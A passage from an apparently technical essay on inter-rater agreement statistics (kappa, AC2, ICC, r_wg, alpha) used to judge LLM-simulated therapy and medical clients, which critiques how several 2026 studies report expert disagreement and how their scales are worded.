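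Real raters have produced a result very close to the first row. In *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), medical students interviewed simulated patients with abdominal complaints. Two medical professors and a chief physician then judged all 2,350 patient replies on two yes/no criteria. Script adherence meant the reply answered the student's question and was internally consistent. Progressive disclosure meant the patient revealed information only when asked.

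At least 99.8% of replies passed on script adherence, where Fleiss' kappa was about 0. On disclosure, 99.3% passed and kappa was 0.31. If these pass rates cover all three experts' answers, the kappa formula implies that any two experts agreed on about 99.6% of replies for script adherence and about 99.0% for disclosure, so raw agreement was higher on the question with the lower kappa.

The same three experts reached a kappa of 0.84 when they sorted the students' messages into eight types, and 0.56 when they judged whether a student needed help, which was true of about a quarter of messages. Carelessness therefore probably doesn't explain the low figures for the patients. Yang and colleagues attribute those figures to the lopsided answers, and call the one for script adherence "degenerate".

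That explanation is right but incomplete. By the same backward calculation, the 0.31 implies that when one expert flagged a reply for poor disclosure, any other expert flagged it only about 31% of the time. The pass rate is therefore good evidence that these experts rarely objected to the patients' replies, but much weaker evidence about which replies were bad. The final label was also the majority vote, so a failure that only one expert noticed counted as a pass.

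Yang and colleagues also planned to use PABAK, a version of kappa that adjusts for lopsided answers. For yes/no questions, it is twice the raw agreement minus 1, which here would be about 0.99 for script adherence and 0.98 for disclosure. These figures are much higher than 0 and 0.31, but they add no information beyond the raw percentages.

### Agreement on scores

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. One common version splits the variation in scores into real differences between the items, differences in the raters' leniency, and leftover noise:

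- Reliability of one rater's score, ICC(2,1) = items / (items + leniency + noise)
- Reliability of the average of k raters, ICC(2,k) = items / (items + (leniency + noise) / k)

Each word stands for a variance. Averaging reduces the leniency and noise but not the real differences between clients, so the second figure is higher whenever such differences exist. If all the clients are equally good, the variance between them is 0, and both figures are 0 however close the raters' scores are.

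Gwet's AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scores by giving partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights, the credit is 1 minus the square of a fraction, which is the difference between the two scores divided by the largest possible difference. On a five-point scale, scores of 4 and 5 get 1 − (1/4)², or about 94% credit. The expected agreement for AC2 is the expected agreement for AC1 multiplied by the sum of the weights for all possible score pairs and divided by the number of options on the scale. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, this multiplies AC1's expected agreement by 18.75 / 5, or 3.75. Weighted kappa gives the same partial credit but calculates expected agreement the way Cohen's kappa does.

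Within-group agreement, written r_wg, needs only one item and several raters:

r_wg = 1 − (variance of the raters' scores / variance of random scores)

On a scale with A options, scores picked at random have a variance of (A² − 1) / 12, which is 2 on a five-point scale. The measure suits a panel that scores a single client, since it doesn't depend on how much clients differ. Its weakness is that it compares experts with people choosing at random from all the options. Experts who look at competent work rarely choose 1 or 2 on a five-point scale, so they will usually agree better than random raters would.

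Suppose one rater gives each of 20 clients a 5, and another gives each a 4. AC2 with quadratic weights is 0.88 and r_wg is 0.75, because the two raters' scores are close together. Weighted kappa and the single-rater ICC are both 0, because neither rater's scores distinguish better clients from worse ones.

### The alphas in Roleplay-doh

Louie and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha for both of their expert comparisons. In one, five outside counselors read transcripts of each client with and without principles. Alpha for which version was better ranged from 0.046 (staying in role) to 0.232 (recommending the client to novices), and was 0.089 for authenticity. Alpha for how much better one version was ranged from 0.023 to 0.082, and on every question it was lower than alpha for which version was better.

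The paper describes the agreement on preferences as low to moderate. Even the 0.232 is only "fair" on the widely used scale of Landis and Koch, which Yang and colleagues also follow, and most of the other figures are "slight". For staying in role, both versions averaged above 6 out of 7, so most differences between them were probably small, which may partly explain the agreement result.

Five judges can disagree about which clients improved and still, on average across 125 comparisons, rate the versions with principles somewhat higher. But when agreement is low, one counselor's judgment of one client is a poor predictor of what another counselor would think.

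The second set of alphas comes from the test of the checking procedure, in which three experts ranked replies from five versions of the system. These are the figures for the 40 difficult cases and for the random ones:

| Version | Adherence, difficult | Adherence, random | Overall, difficult | Overall, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 0.208 | 0.226 | 0.444 | 0.440 |
| Without yes/no questions | 0.411 | 0.130 | 0.528 | 0.311 |
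| Without added criteria | 0.492 | 0.174 | 0.592 | 0.498 |
| Simple version | 0.644 | 0.607 | 0.786 | 0.747 |

Experts agreed much more about the simple version, which checked and rewrote the draft in one step. This is odd, but ties probably explain it. When several versions produced the same reply, Louie and colleagues gave them all the same rank. Their table has no ranking alphas for unchecked GPT-4, which suggests that they calculated agreement on each version's comparison with it. If so, whenever the simple version left the draft unchanged, all three experts recorded a tie without having to judge anything. Louie and colleagues report that this version had a disproportionately high tie rate.

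Automatic ties could raise alpha considerably without any improvement in the experts' judgment. Suppose two experts compare 20 pairs of replies, choose "better" or "worse" at random, and agree on 10, so alpha is about 0. The software then enters a tie for both experts on 20 more pairs, in which the replies are identical. The experts now agree on 30 of 40 pairs, and alpha rises to about 0.6 if better, worse and tied are unordered categories. If the distance function instead places a tie halfway between better and worse, alpha stays at about 0, so the effect depends on a technical choice that few readers would think to check.

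Ties that the experts chose themselves can instead lower alpha. On adherence, 24 of the 40 comparisons between the full procedure and unchecked GPT-4 ended in a tie after the majority vote. When one answer is that common, the agreement expected by chance is high, so a few disagreements over the remaining cases lower alpha a lot. The 0.208 may therefore understate agreement and the 0.644 may overstate it, so the gap between them isn't good evidence that the simple version's replies were easier to judge.

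The alphas for the random cases leave out the 34 with five identical replies, which removes the most obvious automatic ties. For awkwardness in the remaining 16, Louie and colleagues report an alpha of 1.0. But no reply was marked as awkward, so the observed and expected disagreement were both 0, which makes alpha strictly undefined and the 1.0 a convention. If one expert had marked one reply as awkward, alpha for that version would have been exactly 0, close to the kappa Yang and colleagues got when almost every reply passed.

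### Why the coefficients can't be ranked

Several studies from 2026 used other coefficients, and their numbers look as if a reader could line them up.

*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang et al., 2026) tested AI educators that explain discharge instructions to simulated hospital patients. Physicians rated the quality of the educators' conversations, not the patients. In *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang et al., 2026), three clinical psychologists judged the simulated patients, including how faithfully each one kept to its clinical profile. In a separate task, two psychiatrists rated AI doctors' diagnostic ideas and questions. In *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (Chai, Yang et al., 2026), therapists rated simulated sessions in which the relationship between client and counselor comes under strain and the counselor tries to repair it.

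| Study | What the experts rated | Raters per item | Coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Simulated patients | 3 | AC2 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Jang and colleagues | AI educators' conversations | 2 | AC2 | 0.87 |
| Jang and colleagues | The same conversations | 2 | Rank correlation | 0.21 |
| Yang and colleagues | Students' interviews | 3 | ICC, average of three | 0.80 to 0.85 |
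| Shin and colleagues | AI doctors' ideas and questions | 2 | ICC, one rater | 0.63 and 0.77 |
| Chai and colleagues | Strain and repair in therapy | 5 | r_wg | 0.54 to 0.67 |

The second and third rows describe the same two physicians and the same 20 conversations. A rank correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order of items, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). The physicians' correlation was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.49, so they may not have agreed on the order at all. Their AC2 was still 0.87 because both gave mostly 4s and 5s.

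The scores for clarity and clinical relevance, two of the four criteria, nearly match the invented example in which one rater always gives 5 and the other always gives 4. One physician gave the top score for clarity in 42 of 45 conversations and for clinical relevance in 40 of 45. The other scored about a point lower. They chose the same score 40% to 55% of the time but were within one point 85% to 90% of the time. Rank correlations were near 0 on these criteria, but 0.43 on naturalness and 0.50 on responsiveness, where the scores varied more.

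Ranking agreement figures would mislead a reader even within this one paper. In a separate exercise, three physicians answered yes/no questions about whether a conversation had covered topics such as a drug's dosage, with an average kappa of 0.69. That is lower than the 0.87 for the other pair, who judged whether a conversation was good, but the rank correlation suggests that the physicians agreed more.

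Shin and colleagues got their AC2 of 0.86 for the patients' fidelity to their profiles, the measure in the table closest to principle adherence. But one psychologist's scores averaged 3.93 out of 5, while the other two averaged 4.87 and 4.75. The strictest psychologist counted it as a violation when a patient denied a symptom that the profile didn't mention. The other two allowed it, as the designers had intended. So the psychologists were partly applying different rules, which a reader couldn't tell from the 0.86 alone. The majority vote, which averaged 4.72, also hides most of the difference between their scores.

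Because r_wg has its own scale, it can't be compared directly with the other figures in the table, where the therapists in the study by Chai and colleagues seem to be the least consistent group. Twenty therapists rated 20 episodes, five therapists to each, on questions such as how plausible the strain was. An r_wg of 0.60 for that question means that the variance among therapists who rated the same episode averaged 0.80. The reported standard deviation for the question is 0.87, a variance of 0.76. If that figure covers all 100 ratings, scores for the same episode differed about as much as scores for different episodes, and an ICC would be close to 0.

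The same holds for the other four questions. The therapists broadly agreed that the episodes were fairly plausible, with averages between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5, but they apparently did not agree on which episodes were more plausible. This level of agreement is enough to support the paper's cautious conclusion about the episodes as a group, but not to pick out the best episodes for training.

Even two ICCs may not be comparable. Yang and colleagues report 0.80 to 0.85 for the average of three experts, but 0.58 to 0.66 for a single expert. The single-expert range is close to the 0.63 that Shin and colleagues report for a single psychiatrist rating diagnostic ideas. ICCs also rise when the items vary more, so the same experts applying the same standards would produce a higher ICC for a mix of weak and strong students than for a uniform group.

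Agreement described in words is even harder to compare. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agreement between two senior physicians as strong. The physicians checked simulated patients in 32 conversations, judging among other things whether each patient turn was consistent with the medical record. The instructions told them to answer Yes for greetings and other turns with no clinical content. If 40% of turns were like that, and the physicians agreed on all of those and 90% of the rest, their overall agreement would be 94%. Counting N/A as a pass causes the same problem. The paper's kappas of 0.92 and 0.89 don't measure agreement between the two physicians, since they compare physicians with a model that scored diagnoses and treatments.

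### Adding raters

If individual experts are unreliable, researchers can average more of them. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this helps:

reliability of m raters = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater. Yang and colleagues' single-expert ICCs range from 0.58 to 0.66. With m = 3, the formula gives 0.81 to 0.85, which matches the reported averages within rounding.

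Solving for m gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability R:

m = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

The formula gives only rough estimates for Roleplay-doh, because an alpha isn't quite the same as a single-rater ICC and the formula is meant for averaged scores rather than majority votes. Ratings of the full procedure's adherence in difficult cases had an alpha of 0.208. At that level, three experts together would have a reliability of about 0.44, and it would take 16 to reach 0.8. The outside counselors' preferences on authenticity had an alpha of 0.089, so reaching 0.8 would take 41 experts. Few research teams could afford that many, and clearer questions would probably help more than extra people.

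The formula also assumes that the new raters are like the old ones and that their errors are independent. Averaging reduces noise, but it can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. If every rater believes that Dana should warm up whenever she hears a kind word, a panel of 50 will be very reliable but will still misjudge her if her creator wanted her to doubt encouragement. Averaging also can't resolve a dispute like the one among the psychologists in *DIPSY*, because it produces a score between two readings of the rule that may match neither. In that case it makes more sense to settle what counts as a violation and rate the disputed cases again.

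### What a study should report

The most useful addition to any coefficient is the table of counts behind it. For two raters and a yes/no question, the table has four numbers: how many replies both raters passed, both failed, only the first failed, and only the second failed. A reader can use these to calculate kappa, AC1 and the raw agreement, and to see whether the raters flagged the same replies. With more raters, the counts can show how many replies one, two or all of them flagged. If some principles apply only under certain conditions, the N/A answers belong in a separate table. Jang and colleagues did something similar when they left out topics absent from a patient's record before calculating agreement, which reduced 525 checklist answers to 468.

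Reporting two coefficients is more informative than reporting one if they can give different results on the same ratings. Kappa and AC1 work well together for yes/no judgments, because a large gap between them is a sign that raters chose one answer much more often than the other. For scores, a study could report AC2 or r_wg with an ICC or a rank correlation. Reporting AC2 with r_wg would add little, because both can be high when raters give every client nearly the same score.

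Intervals matter most when failures are rare, because kappa then depends on a handful of replies. In the example with 5 flags each, kappa is 0.60 if the raters share three of them and 0.80 if they share four. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the coefficient for each. They should draw whole conversations instead of single replies, because replies from one client aren't independent.

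If a client breaks its principles in only 5 of 1,000 replies, there are too few failures to test the raters well, whichever statistic is used. It is better to mix in replies with known faults. Researchers could take a turn in which the counselor encourages Dana, replace "Maybe. I don't know" with "Thanks, I needed to hear that," and see whether the raters notice. They could also make her hesitate over a simple question, to test whether raters catch a principle applied where it doesn't belong. Her creator should confirm that each altered reply is wrong.

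Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, used a method of this kind for simulated patients with depression. They made controlled substitutions, guided by a structured catalog of medical concepts, to check both the human annotators and a model doing the same job. The human annotators had a kappa of 0.73 on whether the simulated patients accurately expressed the medical facts in their profiles.

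With planted faults, each rater gets a detection rate that doesn't depend on how often the client fails on its own. A rater who catches 40 of 50 planted faults has a detection rate of 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. The rater's false alarm rate on replies that the creator approved should appear beside it, since a rater who flags every reply will also catch every planted fault.

Results for the planted replies need to stay separate from those for ordinary ones, because adding failures makes the answers more evenly split and can raise kappa even if the raters judge no better. Jang and colleagues similarly warn that agreement on their set of 80 medical claims doesn't describe agreement on typical claims, because they deliberately included many that a model considered harmful or contrary to the patient's record.

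## Why qualified experts disagree

Outside counselors who compared the Roleplay-doh clients with and without principles often preferred different versions. Louie and colleagues read the reasons they gave and found that counselors who disagreed tended to notice the same behavior. For one client, two counselors agreed that the version without principles resolved its problems too quickly, and that the version with principles let the listener ask questions and explore. One of them still preferred the version without principles because she or he found it expressive and realistic, and found the other version formulaic and robotic. The client's creator thought the version with principles "talks like an actual person would" and gave just enough detail while staying brief.

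The experts may have disagreed because short replies can sound like either a guarded person or a model following a rule to be brief. If the paper numbers its participants the same way throughout, this client's replies averaged about 255 tokens without principles and 113 with them.

Two counselors may disagree even though both read the transcript carefully, or because one of them skimmed it. An agreement coefficient would be the same in either case, but the remedy would be different, so it matters why they disagree.

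### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose the counselor tells Dana, the invented night nurse, that getting through those months took real strength, and she answers, "I suppose. Somebody had to." Her principle is to doubt encouragement. One expert gives the reply 5 out of 5 for adherence and another gives it 2. The low score could have any of four explanations, and each would leave a different pattern in a larger set of ratings:

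| Source | Why the expert gave a 2 | Pattern in the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Overlooked the word "suppose" | The same expert gives a different score on a second reading |
| Vague wording | Took "doubt" to mean openly disagreeing | Disagreement clusters on this principle and shrinks after a rewording |
| Different severity | Saw the same mild doubt but rarely gives more than a 3 | The expert scores everything lower by a similar amount, in much the same order |
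| Different standards | Thinks a realistic client would have started to accept support by now | The gap is large on some criteria and small or reversed on others, and it survives rereading and rewording |

The only direct way to test whether carelessness explains disagreement is to have experts rate the same replies again. Suppose several counselors rate a set of replies twice, a few weeks apart. Half the average squared difference between a counselor's two scores for a reply estimates the random variance. If that is 0.2, and the variance left after accounting for the quality of the replies and how harshly each counselor scores is 0.8, then the other 0.6, or three-quarters of what is left, is stable disagreement that more careful reading won't remove.

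Few researchers collect repeat ratings from the same person. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported them. Researchers also haven't settled how long to wait between the two ratings, and a rater who remembers the first score will look more consistent than they are.

Vague wording and different standards are the hardest causes of disagreement to tell apart. One test is to ask the experts, before they see any replies, to explain in their own words what would earn a score of 5. If their explanations differ, the wording is at least part of the problem. If they give the same explanation and still disagree confidently about the replies, better wording probably won't help much.

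Experts may also lack the information or background to judge. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), eight to ten experts rated each session between an AI counselor and a simulated client. They agreed especially poorly on how well the counselor softened the client's arguments against change. The clients had shown little resistance, so the experts had little softening to judge.

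Three physicians compared two patient simulators in *Think Like a Doctor*, and their agreement across all 41 cases was no better than chance (Fleiss' kappa = −0.06). One of them, a gastroenterologist, called the simulators comparable in 22 cases, mostly ones outside gastroenterology. Agreement rose sharply in the 19 cases where the gastroenterologist preferred one simulator. Part of the rise is automatic, because leaving out one rater's ties removes many of the possible disagreements. Still, the link with specialty suggests that the gastroenterologist was unsure, not that the three had different ideas of a realistic patient.

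### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The most detailed recent study of the problem is about AI assistants rather than simulated clients. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages, for a total of 360 answers.

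Three certified psychiatrists, with 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience, scored the answers. They first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, discussing what each score meant and comparing practice ratings. Each then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Together they gave 8,640 ratings. Afterward, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

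Agreement was poor on all eight factors. The single-rater ICC, which measures the reliability of one psychiatrist's score, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The last two columns of the table are new calculations showing how far psychiatrist B's and C's average scores were above or below psychiatrist A's.

| Factor | Single-rater ICC | B compared with A | C compared with A |
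|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.28 | −1.69 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.37 | +0.45 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.38 | +0.41 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | −0.50 | −0.49 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.54 | −1.25 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | −0.66 | −0.73 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | −0.47 | −0.69 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | −0.22 | −0.40 |

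B gave lower scores than A on every factor, by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which looks mostly like a difference in strictness. C scored far below A on boundaries and empathy but above A on both harm factors, which is harder to explain by strictness alone.

In the written scales, a 5 on either harm factor means no harm, so C apparently judged the answers safer than the other two psychiatrists did. Jafari and colleagues instead take C's high scores to mean that C saw the most harm, and treat this as a sign of a coherent outlook. But C averaged 4.73 and 4.78 on these factors, so on their reading C would have thought nearly all the answers were very dangerous. Their reading would also make C the strictest on almost everything, in which case severity could largely explain C's scores.

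The psychiatrists differed most over boundaries, the factor for how clearly an answer states the AI's limits and recommends professional help. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, or 92%. C also gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A gave a 4, but this is little evidence of direct opposition, because the figure would have been about 92% even if their scores were unrelated.

Jafari and colleagues interpret the Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 for boundaries as C systematically scoring low where others scored high, but a negative alpha doesn't require that. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither ranked any answer above another.

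The interviews explain Expert C's scores better than the coefficients do. C gave high marks only when an answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and C was surprised that so few answers did. C's scores are consistent with this, since the 28 answers that didn't get a 2 must have averaged about 3.6. Expert A thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy.

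Jafari and colleagues call this a conflict of values that no adjustment to the scale could settle. I doubt 

that the evidence goes that far, because the wording of the scale left room for both readings. A 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 meant a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. An answer that had no disclaimer, didn't overstep and recommended a doctor fitted neither description. C resolved the gap by looking for the disclaimer and A by looking for the recommendation.

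The interviews also revealed three broader outlooks. A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that couldn't. B worried that a safe but cold answer would make the user close the chat and not try again. C emphasized culture and how little an AI knows about its users' circumstances. B also pointed out that each psychiatrist had to imagine the person receiving the answer, and said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." If so, some of the disagreement came from missing information.

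Disagreement was somewhat greater where the stakes were higher. The three scores for an answer about suicidal thoughts differed from their mean by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The paper's abstract says that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but its table shows slightly more for hallucinations than for either.

With only three psychiatrists, an outlook can't be separated from the habits of the one person who held it. They described their outlooks after finishing the ratings, so they may partly have been explaining scores they had already given. Each scored every answer only once, so the study didn't measure carelessness. The material also differs from role-play. Asking whether a reply could hurt someone makes sense for an assistant advising a suicidal user, but much less sense for a simulated client like Dana. The reliabilities therefore don't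 carry over to such clients, though counselors may well differ in a similar way about what a good practice client should do.

### What an average of eleven experts would mean

Across all eight factors, the single-rater ICC was 0.269. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the three psychiatrists' scores should raise reliability to 0.525, which is what Jafari and colleagues report. Reaching 0.80 would take about 11 raters:

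0.80 × (1 − 0.269) / (0.269 × (1 − 0.80)) = 10.9

For boundaries alone, it would take 42.

An average rating can be reliable and still reflect a standard that nobody holds. If psychiatrist A gives an answer a 4 and psychiatrist C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which on the written scale means a partial disclaimer and slightly too much direction, and neither psychiatrist thought that. The average would also depend on who was invited. Even if both panels were large and very reliable, one made up mostly of psychiatrists like A would average about 3.8 on boundaries, while one made up mostly of psychiatrists like C would average about 2.1.

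### Recognizing a principle and preferring a reply

Experts may agree more about whether a reply follows a principle than about whether it is the right reply. Sinha, Guttal and colleagues (2026), in *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, tested this with principles for the therapist's side of the conversation. The principles came from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which helps people examine the thoughts behind their distress:

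- Validation and reflection: acknowledge the person's feelings without challenging them.
- Socratic questioning: ask questions that help the person examine a belief.
- Alternative perspective: gently offer another way to see the situation.

At each turn, a model drafted one reply under each principle and sent the one it scored highest. Eight reviewers read a ten-turn conversation from each of three models. For each reply, they rated from 0 to 4 how strongly each principle appeared and chose whether to keep the reply, replace it with another draft, or reject all the drafts.

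| Model | Validation (alpha) | Socratic questioning (alpha) | Alternative perspective (alpha) | Preferred reply (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.099 |
| Gemma3 | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.123 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.024 |

For Mistral, and to some extent for Gemma3, the reviewers agreed moderately on whether a reply used Socratic questioning. They hardly agreed on which reply to prefer. The kappa for Gemma3 implies that two reviewers made the same choice about 51% of the time, compared with the 45% expected by chance. Alpha and kappa aren't directly comparable, but agreement this close to chance is low.

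The pattern is weaker than the paper suggests. Sinha and colleagues write that validation consistently got the highest confidence ratings and the lowest agreement, but neither is true for GPT-OSS. Each agreement score (alpha) is based on only about ten replies and has no confidence interval. The percentages for Mistral are consistent with 63 ratings, though eight reviewers rating ten turns should produce 80. The researchers also recoded "Not Applicable" as 0, so replies where a principle was irrelevant are counted together with replies where it was missing.

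The reviewers included a professor with a background in clinical psychology, a professor of computer science, three graduate students in psychology and two people from industry. Some of their disagreement about the best reply may reflect differences in training rather than in clinical standards.

Socratic questioning was probably easier to agree on because raters can see a question in the text, whereas almost any warm reply validates the user a little. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI, reported a similar gap in agreement. Two experts' ratings had a kappa of 0.80 for how soothing a response was, but only 0.40 for how far it endorsed what the user had said. The lower figure is a rough estimate, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

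### Clearer scales and discussion

The boundaries scale would be easy to improve by having raters answer separately whether the reply says it comes from an AI, whether it diagnoses or prescribes, and whether it recommends professional help where needed. If A and C agreed on all three, any remaining dispute would be about whether a disclaimer is necessary.

Clearer instructions can reduce disagreement. In *FactPICO* (2024), evaluators checked plain-language summaries of medical studies, and their agreement on the first 30 documents was low. It improved significantly after the researchers made the instructions more detailed, though not for every question. The evaluators then discussed the documents they had disagreed about most, and agreed even more on 15 new documents that they rated independently. This suggests that they had learned a common rule rather than just settled the cases they discussed.

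But a more precise scale can also produce agreement by adopting one expert's view over another's. If a score of 4 explicitly required a disclaimer, A would have to score like C without having changed their mind. Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions both when the wording is unclear and when a judgment depends on personal values, but in the second case, writing the instructions means deciding whose values to use.

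New wording may also do little to change how strictly each expert scores. Jang and colleagues call for better-defined scales for clarity and clinical relevance, but a clearer description of a score of 3 won't help much when a physician gives nearly every conversation the top score.

Medical schools have tried for decades to train examiners to score alike. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies of this training and found inconsistent results. Sometimes training mainly made examiners stricter. In a randomized trial with 171 assessors from 12 medical schools, one group watched and discussed two sample performances before scoring. Their scores were no more accurate overall but were more accurate for borderline performances, and the examiners furthest from the rest varied less. By analogy, a panel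 rating simulated clients might benefit most from discussing replies that only partly follow a principle.

Tavares (2026), in *‘Ritualistic’ examiner training and calibration*, objects to calibration as a goal. Two examiners can give the same score for different reasons, and treating every difference between them as noise assumes that there is one true score. Tavares would instead prepare examiners to understand the task and notice their own habits of interpretation. Jafari and colleagues add that agreement after a long discussion may reflect conformity, since panel members can persuade each other of a view they wouldn't have reached independently.

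These objections apply more to realism than to adherence. There may be no single answer to whether a real client would warm up after twenty minutes, but there usually is one to whether Dana's creator wanted her to warm up, and experts can find it by including the creator in their discussion.

Discussion also takes time, so it helps to know which items need it. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people rate the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments, and measured each rater's uncertainty separately from the disagreement between raters. They added context to items that left individuals unsure, and used discussion to write new guidelines for items on which people disagreed. For the most uncertain tenth of items, context reduced individual uncertainty by 21% and 26% on the two tasks, and the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% and 11%. Adding context to every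 item, however, raised disagreement by 2% and 4%. Dana could similarly show the whole conversation to raters who can't decide, and save the meeting for replies on which raters are confident but disagree.

### Votes and statistical models

A majority vote is a simple defense against carelessness, because two attentive raters can outvote one who misread a reply. It works badly when raters' standards differ. If a rating of 3 or higher counts as adequate boundaries, A passed every answer, so B decided the result whenever C failed one. If another psychiatrist like C replaced A, more than nine in ten answers would fail. The published label would not show that the outcome had depended on the choice of one rater.

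Louie and colleagues decided against using a majority vote to compare simulated clients as a whole because their early raters often disagreed. Their mixed-effects model adjusts for some judges scoring more harshly than others, but it estimates a single gain for all judges. If one counselor finds terse clients robotic, that disagreement becomes part of the unexplained variation.

A model could estimate a separate gain for each judge, or for each group of judges with a similar outlook. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such methods, distinguishes individual from group differences because a model has to represent them differently. Separating the two takes many more raters than most studies have. With only one psychiatrist per outlook, a model can't separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. A model also can't recover distinctions that a rater didn't make. Adding 1.69 points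 to all of C's boundary scores would raise their average to A's, but 92% of them would still be identical.

### Describing first, and asking the creator

The counselors who disagreed about whether the formulaic client was realistic had already agreed on much of what it did. A rating form could record behavior and realism separately. Raters would first answer descriptive questions, such as "Did the client question the encouragement?" and "Did the client offer a solution without being asked?", and then say whether the behavior was realistic. Only the descriptive answers would be used to measure adherence, so disagreement about realism wouldn't affect the result.

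Experts never completely separate observation from judgment, because what they expect influences what they see. *Teaching raters to see*, a paper on training assessors, describes observation, interpretation and judgment as influencing one another rather than following a fixed order. In *Exploring assessor cognition as a source of score variability*, examiners who talked through their scoring used different frames of reference for the same task. A counselor who expects clients to be guarded may not hear "I suppose" as doubt. Descriptive questions can also miss the point of a principle if they cover only what is easy to observe.

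The client's creator is best placed to judge whether a reply follows a principle, since the principle is supposed to express what that person wanted. Outside raters could judge the replies first and send only the ones they disagree on to the creator, who would decide without knowing which version of the client produced them. This would also reveal principles that the software had worded badly.

The creator's ruling also has weaknesses. Creators want their clients to succeed and may reinterpret a principle to fit a reply they like. Different creators also write contradictory principles, so a client that scores 90% by one creator's standard isn't necessarily better than one that scores 80% by another's. A creator can also be satisfied that Dana behaves as intended but be wrong about how exhausted nurses talk.

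For realism, Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their outlook before they rate anything, then reporting the scores by outlook instead of averaging them. Counselors, for example, would say on the form whether they think most new clients are guarded or expressive. A trainer could then see which counselors found Dana convincing, and choose based on the clients trainees are likely to meet.

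## What an incomplete list of principles leaves unmeasured

Under strict scoring, a reply passes only if it follows every applicable principle, so a simulated client can score higher just because its list of principles is shorter. Two raters can give the same replies very different scores if one checks ten principles and the other checks only one.

In *Eeyore*, Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to play people with depression, each with a profile of about 20 traits such as age, symptoms and habits of thought. When GPT-4o checked more than 4,000 replies against the profiles, the average reply fit 96.0% of the traits, but only 31.7% of replies fit all of them. With shorter profiles, more replies would probably have fit every trait.

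An adherence score also doesn't measure behavior that the list omits. Suppose Dana, the invented night nurse, doubts every compliment and keeps every reply short, but within ten minutes of starting the session works out why she can't sleep and makes a plan to fix it. Her adherence is 100%, because neither of her two principles is about how fast she improves.

### The principles that 25 counselors wrote

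The 25 creators in the main Roleplay-doh study wrote 123 principles. Their lists ranged from one to ten principles, with a median of five. Louie and colleagues sorted the principles into seven themes. The last column of the table is a new estimate of how often five counselors would all leave a theme out.

| Theme | Clients with it (of 25) | Chance that five counselors all omit it |
|---|---|---|
| Show emotions in detail, with examples | 19 | 0.1% |
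| Be concise and don't share too much | 14 | 2% |
| Mistrust the idea of seeking help at first | 14 | 2% |
| Seek solutions and show insight over time | 12 | 4% |
| Be less self-aware and more disorganized | 9 | 11% |
| Use colloquial language | 7 | 19% |
| Share feelings without seeking solutions | 3 | 53% |

Some of these themes contradict each other. Louie and colleagues point to the two opposite themes about solutions and to the contrast between disorganized clients and concise, direct ones. They see these contradictions as a reason to doubt that one set of principles could define a realistic patient.

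The counts also imply some tension within individual lists. Of the 25 clients, 19 had a principle about emotional detail and 14 had one about not sharing too much, so at least eight had both. A client can follow both by saying little at first and more later, but a rater can check this only if the principles specify when each applies.

A typical list covers less than half of the themes. The counts add up to 78, or about three themes per client. At least ten clients had no principle about whether to seek solutions, and 18 had none about colloquial language. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because a creator had no reason to correct GPT-4 when it already behaved as they wanted.

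Louie and colleagues warn that the principles are not exhaustive. To save time, they had counselors stop giving feedback before the conversation ended naturally, so the counselors may not have dealt with every problem. They also asked only for challenging clients that would suit novices, which narrowed the range of behavior.

Even common expectations can be missing from a published list. Louie and colleagues compared their themes with principles from two 2023 studies of AI patients. Three themes were new, including the one about showing emotions in detail, which 19 of the 25 clients had.

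### Why experts leave things out

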